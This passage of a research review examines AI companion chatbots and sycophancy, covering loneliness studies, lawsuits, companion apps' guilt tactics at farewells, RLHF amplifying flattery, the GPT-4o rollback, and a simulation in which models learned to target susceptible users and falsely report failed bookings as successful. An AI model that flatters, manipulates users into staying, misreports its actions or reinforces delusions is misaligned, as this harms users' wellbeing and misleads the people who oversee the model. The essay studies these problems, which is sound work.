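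Feeds also carry messages and photographs from people the user knows, so time spent on them is partly time spent with friends. A companion chatbot can occupy the same hours without any contact with another person. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add in *Living with AI Companions* that the user's friends and family then lose the user's company. If that happened often enough, it could affect people who had never used a chatbot. An experiment on individual users would miss this, just as experiments on feeds miss their effects on society.

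### Is attachment a deeper target than attention?

The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit known for criticising social media, argues that platforms competed for attention, while companies now compete for what its *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026) calls "our capacity for human connection and bonding". The argument comes largely from the researcher Zak Stein, and the Center's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready* sets it out at length.

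Stein starts from the bond between infants and their caregivers. The mental system behind that bond also shapes a person's identity and later relationships, and he considers the quality of those relationships the main predictor of mental health. Companion chatbots engage the same system by simulating feelings they don't have. People then confide in software instead of friends or parents, and their human relationships deteriorate. Stein expects the greatest damage to come from millions of mild cases in which people come to prefer machines, rather than from the breakdowns that make the news. He compares giving up a social media feed to recovering from substance abuse, and giving up a companion chatbot to leaving an abusive partner.

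The best-supported part of this argument is that some users become attached. Psychologists look for four signs of attachment: a person wants to stay close to someone, suffers when separated, turns to them for comfort, and gains the confidence to do other things. De Freitas finds evidence of all four among users of companion chatbots, though he considers the evidence for the fourth the weakest. In one study he describes, users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their chatbot than to anyone except close family. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, users' posts on Reddit became sadder and more often described the companion they had known as gone.

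When the same researchers asked ChatGPT users how close they felt to it, the users ranked it below every human relationship on the list, including those with strangers. The Replika results therefore describe people who chose a product built for companionship and kept using it, not users of assistants in general.

There is much less evidence that these bonds damage people's ability to form human ones. Stein has studied dozens of cases of severe harm, but cases that come to a researcher's attention because something went wrong can't show how common such harm is. He also suggests that spending hours trying to read the mind of something that doesn't have one could disrupt people's sense of reality through the brain's mirror neurons. The essay includes no experiment that tests this hypothesis. People also become attached to pets, usually without harm, and De Freitas thinks that attachment to a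 chatbot can be good for some users.

"Deeper" could mean that attachment to a chatbot is harder to give up than a habit of scrolling, or that it does people more harm. The evidence on Replika users gives some support to the first claim. Testing the second requires measuring how people's wellbeing and relationships change.

### How many people use chatbots for company

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship vary widely with the definition. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. They used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT (68%) for this far more often than products designed for companionship (5%).

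Teenagers report more use of AI companions. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had tried an AI companion, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. About a third had chosen one over a person for a serious conversation. But only 12% used one for emotional or mental health support, so the 72% includes many teenagers who were curious or playing.

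Even users of a companion product may not describe their use as companionship. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 adults who used Character.AI, and 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it. Yet when asked to describe their relationship with the chatbot, 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the participants who donated their chat histories, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship.

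Companies' figures look much smaller because they count conversations or messages instead of people. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude had an emotional or personal purpose, and that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. In OpenAI's research that year, 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. These figures are compatible with the British survey, since someone who asks an assistant for help with work a hundred times and confides in it twice would count in the survey as a user for emotional support. But the companies' figures are hard to reconcile with the Center for Humane Technology's statement that therapy and companionship have become the leading use of AI.

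A small share of a very large number of users is still many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed heightened emotional attachment to it, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people and 0.07% is about 560,000.

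OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect because they are rare. In addition, the two estimates of crises count any distress that appears in chats, whatever its cause. A product used by a tenth of humanity will have many users who were already ill or suicidal when they opened it.

### Relief from loneliness

Many people say companion chatbots help them, and short experiments support this claim. De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot called Jessie, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a scale from 0 to 100, average loneliness fell by about 7 points after talking to either the chatbot or the stranger. It rose by 5 points among those who did nothing, and YouTube made no clear difference. The groups were small, with only 54 people assigned to the chatbot, and the researchers had excluded about half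 of those they recruited, mostly for wrong answers to a confusing question about the survey. The results held when they included the people who had failed that question.

In a larger, week-long experiment, the 314 people who talked to Jessie every day were about 6 points less lonely after each conversation than before it, an effect of 0.20 SD. This relief didn't accumulate. Loneliness fell gradually over the week, but it also fell in a comparison group that only filled in a short daily questionnaire.

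To test what made the difference, the researchers then gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on the same model. Jessie reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant by 2.1, while a chatbot that could do little except arithmetic and grammar had no effect. Jessie also scored 71 out of 100 for making people feel "heard", compared with 25 for the formal assistant. Jessie's warm manner therefore seems to produce most of the relief, and it also encourages attachment.

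Longer comparisons are less favourable to chatbots. De Freitas describes an experiment by Li and others in which texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen student did, although the students had met briefly beforehand. Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

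Some of the reported benefits are much larger than a few points on a loneliness scale. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 volunteered, in answer to an open question, that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show what those students would have done without the app. In the Common Sense survey, 18% of teenagers reported a more ordinary benefit, using companions to practise social interaction. Some people who turn to a chatbot at three in the morning may have no friend to call instead.

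### Four weeks with warmer and colder models

Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested what happens when a model's replies invite a relationship. They first found a direction in the internal numbers of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponded to this behaviour. Adding a multiple of it while the model wrote a reply made the reply warmer, and subtracting it made the reply colder:

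adjusted state = original state + λ × direction

With λ at 1, the model expressed emotion and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while at −1 it was formal and distant. The researchers used five settings between these extremes to vary warmth by degrees. Participants couldn't easily undo the setting by asking the model to behave differently.

The 2,028 British participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British politics. Here is how the warmer versions compared with the colder ones:

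| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points |
| How helpful the AI was | No detectable difference |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
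| Social health after four weeks | No detectable difference |

Participants enjoyed the warmth less over time. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They also felt less understood over the month, while their sadness at the end of conversations grew. Kirk and colleagues compare this to research on addiction, which has found that people can want something more while liking it less. By their definition, 23% of participants followed that pattern. They estimate one additional case for every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm version rather than politics with a cold one.

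Such a case means only that someone's ratings of the AI fell while their sadness at the end of conversations rose, and it is not a diagnosis. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and many of them might soon have stopped missing the AI.

Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to about 0.28, so many ordinary assistants were already in the range where added warmth increases attachment.

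The estimate for emotional health has a margin of error of 0.05 SD in either direction, which nearly rules out a difference as large as the 0.06 SD improvement from leaving Facebook before the 2020 election. But the Facebook study compared using a product with not using it, whereas this trial compared the same product behaving in two different ways. The closest thing to a group without AI was a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation in the month. People who discussed personal matters every weekday ended up with about the same emotional health as this group, and those who discussed politics did slightly better. Participants weren't randomly divided between the two studies, so the comparison is only a rough guide, but it gives no sign that a month of confiding in a chatbot harmed or helped the average person.

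### The ChatGPT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a similar trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*).

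The March 2025 version of the paper reported that people in the voice groups were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed, once the analysis adjusted for how long they had used it. The abstract of a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. Adjusting for time could mislead here because the voices led people to talk for longer. Many accounts still repeat the earlier findings about voice, which now look unreliable.

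According to both versions, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is the trial's most quoted result, but it doesn't come from random assignment. Participants chose how long to talk, and a person having a bad month might well talk for longer.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, and the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

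### Loneliness over a year

Surveys of existing users cover the heavy, voluntary use that trials mostly lack. In a survey of Character.AI users published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower wellbeing than those who used them for other reasons. Heavier use by itself was associated with higher wellbeing in the survey answers, but the gap between companionship users and others was wider among intensive users and among those who disclosed more about themselves.

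The finding on disclosure is striking because confiding in other people usually goes with feeling better. But it was significant only when the researchers defined companionship users as the roughly 130 people who gave companionship as their main reason. When they used people's descriptions of the relationship instead, the pattern was no longer clear. The donated chats also suggest a simple explanation, since conversations with a lot of disclosure were often about emotional distress (61%) or suicidal thoughts (18%), and people with these problems would have low wellbeing whomever they told.

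Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) went further than the paper, stating that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse. Participants answered the survey only once, so it could not show whether anyone got worse. Zhang describes companion chatbots as a "social snack" that relieves loneliness briefly without nourishing anybody. That description fits the short experiments better than this survey.

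Zhang and colleagues surveyed the Character.AI users again about a year later in *Living with AI Companions*. Of the 1,182 original participants, 439 responded, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. Those who used chatbots more at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. This is consistent with chatbots displacing friends, but the effect was small. Chatbot use one standard deviation higher at the start was associated, through continued use, with wellbeing only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use rose before or after that time fell.

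Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, took measurements more often, surveying more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. People who increased their use of chatbots for company later reported more loneliness, and people who felt less connected went on to increase their use.

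The two halves of the vicious circle that news reports often describe came from different measures. Chatbot use predicted loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted chatbot use, but not the reverse. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

Repeated surveys are better than a single one because they can show which change came first, but the order of events doesn't establish the cause. Suppose a man moves to a new city in March. He misses his friends and starts talking to a chatbot in April, and by June the novelty of the city has worn off and he feels lonelier. The surveys would show rising chatbot use followed by rising loneliness even if the chatbot had no effect or made the move slightly easier. Researchers can adjust for how lonely he was in February, but they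 can't adjust for the move if they never asked about it.

Dropout is another difficulty. In the follow-up of Character.AI users, those with heavier use and higher wellbeing at the start were less likely to return, so the study may have lost many of its most contented heavy users. The researchers' corrections covered only the differences they had measured.

An experiment modelled on the Facebook deactivation studies would be more informative. Researchers could pay regular users of companion chatbots to stop for six weeks and compare them with users who carried on. However, results from the first weeks might mostly reflect the distress of separation, and the experiment would be difficult to run ethically with people who rely on a chatbot when they feel suicidal.

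### When the user says goodbye

A social media feed keeps people scrolling by always having another post ready, while a companion chatbot can respond when a user decides to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers examined the app's reply.

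Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user's departure. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for mental wellbeing and run by a public benefit corporation. It never used these tactics, which shows that companion chatbots don't have to.

People often leave without saying goodbye, so the tactics affect a smaller share of conversations than of farewells. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23% included a farewell. If chatbots responded to 37% of farewells with a tactic, the tactics would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. The estimate is crude because the conversations came from different chatbots, and people said goodbye more often in longer conversations.

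To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay | 42 | 0.9 |
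| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 | 1.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |

The last reply worked by making people curious, and few objected to it. The more aggressive replies worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. People did not stay longer because they were enjoying themselves. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings.

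Most of these delays lasted less than a minute, and a further experiment found that the tactics made people more inclined to stop using an app, so a company that wanted to keep its customers would have reason to avoid the cruder tactics. But the participants had talked to the chatbot for only 15 minutes. De Freitas suggests in his later paper that such appeals would be more effective at keeping attached users in the conversation, because leaving would mean giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them. Guilt played no detectable part in the experiment, and nobody knows whether it would after a year of daily conversation.

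The tests of the apps also don't establish that companies chose these tactics. A model trained on romantic fiction and users' roleplay could act like a clingy lover without being instructed to. However, companies can measure how this behavior affects use, and they decide whether to keep it.

### The Character.AI lawsuits and the first laws

The most serious accusations concern teenagers. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and Google, which had licensed its technology. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after months of intense conversations with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Other families later sued over suicides and self-harm.

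The legal protection platforms have for users' posts fits these cases poorly, because the company's own model writes a companion chatbot's messages. Character Technologies instead argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at that stage and let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. That November, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

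New York and California have since regulated companion chatbots directly. New York's law took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a way to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and direct users to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's law followed in January 2026 and also requires a procedure for suicidal users. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. They must also take steps to keep chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for these users. People harmed by a violation can sue.

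The rules on suicide address the gravest danger, even if it affects a small share of users. Reminders that the chatbot is a machine may do less. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial became attached even though they knew they were talking to an AI and most continued to believe that AI is not conscious. Three hours between reminders is also a long time, since a typical conversation in these studies lasted 15 minutes or less. Neither law specifically forbids a chatbot from pleading with a user who is trying to leave.

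## Flattery learned from user feedback

An assistant can learn to flatter even if no one at the company intends it, because its training rewards replies that people rate highly, and people tend to like being agreed with. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Current assistants affirm users much more often than human strangers do, but the evidence that this changes users' later behavior is weaker.

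### How ratings become training

To build a reward model, developers show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They then train the model so that its scores predict people's choices. The usual formula is one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is a reply's score. If two replies have equal scores, the formula predicts that half of people will choose each one. The prediction depends only on A's score minus the other reply's score, which equals the logarithm of the odds that people choose A.

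Developers then train the assistant to earn high scores. An assistant trained only to raise its score could drift into odd text that exploits the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The training then tries to maximise

average reward − c × KL(new model ‖ original model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and c is the weight on the penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a known solution to this problem. The ideal result of the training is to multiply the original probability of each reply by e^(r/c), and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

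Suppose a man asks whether the first chapter of his novel is ready to send to publishers, and it isn't. The original model answers yes 20% of the time and otherwise explains what needs fixing. Raters comparing the two kinds of reply choose the yes 55% of the time, so the reward gap is the logarithm of 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.20. If the penalty weight is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a yes by e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.86, so the trained model answers yes about 65% of the time.

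The table shows how often the trained model would agree if the raters' preference or the penalty weight were different.

| Raters choosing the agreeing reply | Penalty weight 0.2 | Penalty weight 0.1 | Penalty weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 8% | 3% | Under 1% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 41% | 65% | 93% |
| 60% | 65% | 94% | Over 99% |

The process that turns a slight preference for agreement into a habit would also turn a slight preference for honesty into near-perfect candour. The example also simplifies by giving all agreeing replies one score and all critical replies another. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, so the table illustrates the mechanism and does not predict how any product will behave.

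A social media feed could show the would-be novelist posts telling writers to ignore their critics, but an assistant can praise his actual chapter and quote his best sentence back to him. Preference training also changes the model for everyone who uses it, including people who never rated a reply and would rather hear about the faults in their own work.

### How often the reward favours agreement

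To see how common such reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

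On most questions, the reward was therefore higher for correcting the user than for agreeing. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of replies, the one they kept agreed with the user's mistake more often on questions where the reward was higher for agreeing, and less often on the others. Across all the questions, the model was more sycophantic after full preference training than before it.

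Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, as happens with a thumbs-up button. A paid rater usually judges a reply to somebody else, so has less reason to mind if it is critical.

Preference training may not be the only source of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that early work by Perez and others found larger models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. A model trained on millions of polite conversations may have learned some of this behavior before anyone rated its replies.

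### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a commercial product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trained such updates by rating the model's replies on several signals, including whether they were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. The weights on these signals shaped the model's behaviour, much as the weights on likes and replies shape a social media feed.

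The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

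OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The automated tests it used to decide on a release had good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly worried about tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users' response was positive, a decision it later called wrong.

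By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account by OpenAI, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and reports that 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

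The episode shows how a company can mistake sycophancy for quality. A trial based on whether users like a model will tend to favour one that flatters them. The episode does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal, because several things changed at once and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The April model was so sycophantic that people noticed within days, but a smaller increase might have passed every test and stayed in use.

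Companies may also choose flattery deliberately. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said models were trained to flatter on purpose after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

### Singling out susceptible users

Five months before the rollback, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had shown in simulation that training on thumbs-up ratings could have much worse results. They repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. In another, an assistant tried to book a ticket and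 got an error that the user couldn't see. Within a few rounds of training, the therapist was encouraging drug use and the booking assistant was claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

Most real users would not reward a therapist for such advice, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users susceptible. Even when these were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background information, and gave them harmful advice while giving everyone else sensible advice. This maximised its ratings, since each group approved of the replies it got. Targeting so few users also made the harm hard to find. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests did not include the kind of user who triggered the behaviour.

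The remedies worked poorly. Adding safety data to the training improved the models' test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying about errors, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

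The experiment depended on invented users, whose ratings the researchers had designed to be exploitable. Later evidence supports parts of its findings. OpenAI trained on thumbs-up ratings the following spring, and its model became more sycophantic. When Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, it found some that had undermined users' ability to make their own decisions, and users had at first rated these positively, according to The Decoder. These cases suggest that people sometimes reward an assistant for conversations that are bad for them, but neither shows a commercial model learning to treat susceptible users differently.

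### How much more assistants affirm than people do

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, approved of what users had done or planned to do. The researchers called this approval social sycophancy because it concerns the user's conduct and self-image rather than a factual claim.

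On average, the models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". The paper's chart shows this gap in percentage points, not as a ratio. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people affirmed the user in 39% of their replies, and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%. The calculation left out replies that took no clear position.

The other two sets of messages described conduct that people would usually criticise. One came from a Reddit forum, "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where readers had ruled against the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The rate ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder. The third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

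This sort of approval can be hard to recognise. Stanford University (2026) reports that the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and mostly used neutral, academic language. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

### What affirmation does to people in a quarrel

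Cheng and colleagues then compared an AI that affirmed the user with one that disapproved, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the Reddit forum and read a single reply. The first experiment also varied whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral, and the second varied whether participants were told it came from a person or an AI. In the third, 800 people each had an eight-round conversation with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The table shows how people who got affirming replies differed from those who got disapproving ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

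| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People preferred affirming replies, which made them less willing to make amends. They also trusted the affirming AI more, and some called it "objective" or "fair". A warm tone didn't change how right people thought they were. People trusted replies less when they believed an AI had written them, but were influenced just as much. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

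These are large differences for one short exchange, but the experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. Cheng and colleagues tried some neutral replies and found that people often took them as approval. The results can't show how much of the difference came from affirmation hardening people's views and how much came from criticism softening them. The live chats also concerned conflicts that no outsider had judged, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been in the right. For the most part, the researchers measured people's intentions minutes after they read a reply.

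Users' preference for flattery matters for training whichever way the effect works. A company sees quality ratings and return visits, which both favoured the affirming model, but it doesn't see whether a user later apologised to his sister.

### Were the human comparisons fair?

*Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026), a comment published in *Science* in July, accepted that training on users' preferences would predictably produce sycophancy. It questioned the comparison with humans, however, because highly rated comments on the internet may not resemble the advice people get in ordinary life, where friends and colleagues also flatter. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) reports that Meng also said reducing sycophancy could make assistants seem less empathetic and harder to use.

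Cheng and colleagues replied, in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an assistant to play. They had compared the models with outsiders who had no stake in the quarrel because many users consider AI a neutral source. The result also held when they replaced Reddit's judgments with those of paid online workers. They agreed that nobody knows whether the gap would be larger or smaller if the human advisers were close to the user.

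*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) made a more direct comparison. The researchers also objected to the use of Reddit, where commenters tend to be argumentative. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. After exclusions, the study had 572 people, including the advisers.

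The AI affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47%. This 40-point gap is close to the 48-point gap in the *Science* study, even though the human advisers this time were strangers in a live, private chat. The habits of Reddit users therefore don't seem to explain most of the difference between AI and people. Friends might still affirm more than strangers do.

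Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy, more rational and more convincing than the human advisers, each by about 0.9 SD. They also thought it was more sycophantic. For both kinds of adviser, participants who found the advice more sycophantic tended to think it was less manipulative.

Yet the advice did not detectably change how much they gave. The average donation was £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice. The differences could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. The evidence against a difference between the AI and no-advice groups was weak, and if that difference were real, it would be a 15% cut in giving.

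Affirmation may also have had little chance to change people's decisions in the donation study, because the alternative was rarely criticism. Someone who plans to give £30 will probably still give it after hearing that it is a fine amount. Flattery might do most harm when it replaces criticism that would have changed a person's mind. In the *Science* experiments, the alternative to an affirming reply was one that told people they were wrong. In the donation study, the human advisers challenged the person's plan in only 3% of conversations, and the AI never did.

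The AI's suggestions also show how far it accommodated users. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9. Testing the model only by asking it directly would therefore have poorly predicted the advice it gave users. Whether the lower amount reflects sycophancy or reasonable respect for somebody else's money is debatable.

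### Reinforced delusions

Affirmation is most dangerous when the user is losing touch with reality. Journalists and support groups have described people who came to believe, over weeks of conversation, that they had made a great discovery or that the chatbot was conscious. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had recorded almost 300 cases by early 2026. It also describes an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

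*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered such episodes. A language model classified the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and in 37.5% the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance. In all but one person's logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

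Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. Like other collections of severe cases, the records can't show how common such episodes are or whether these people would have become deluded without a chatbot. Sycophancy appeared throughout, but it is also common in ordinary conversations.

Chandra and colleagues used a simulation to test whether sycophancy alone could be enough. The simulated user is perfectly rational and begins with no opinion on a question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, she says which answer she leans towards, and the chatbot mentions one of two pieces of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports what she just said, even if it has to make it up. She assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief accordingly.

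Each piece of evidence raises or lowers her odds by a factor of 1.5, so she becomes 99% certain of something false once replies supporting the wrong side outnumber those supporting the right side by twelve. This almost never happened within 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot, but it happened about half the time with one that was always sycophantic, because her first leaning was as likely to be wrong as right and every later reply confirmed it.

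The researchers then limited the sycophantic chatbot to true statements. False certainty became less common but did not disappear, because the chatbot could still select which facts to present. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped but did not solve the problem. This part of the danger is not new, since a feed that selects true but one-sided posts could mislead people in the same way. But an assistant has more to work with, because users tell it what they believe at each step and it can invent evidence.

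The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or doctor, and learns only from the chatbot. The result shows that even a rational person can become deluded, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many people would. It may apply best to people who have withdrawn from everyone else.

### Whether newer models flatter less

Current models have nearly stopped giving in to users on the simplest tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used an older test that checks, for instance, whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Three recent models scored zero for sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, question type and prompting method. The sample was small, and such results mostly show that the test has become too easy.

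Results on harder tests are less favourable. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that every one gave users more considerations for their view than against it. It found no significant trend in sycophancy among models released since 2024. Individual companies' models have become more sycophantic in some releases and less in others. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in version 2.0 to 1.83 in version 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in version 3.0.

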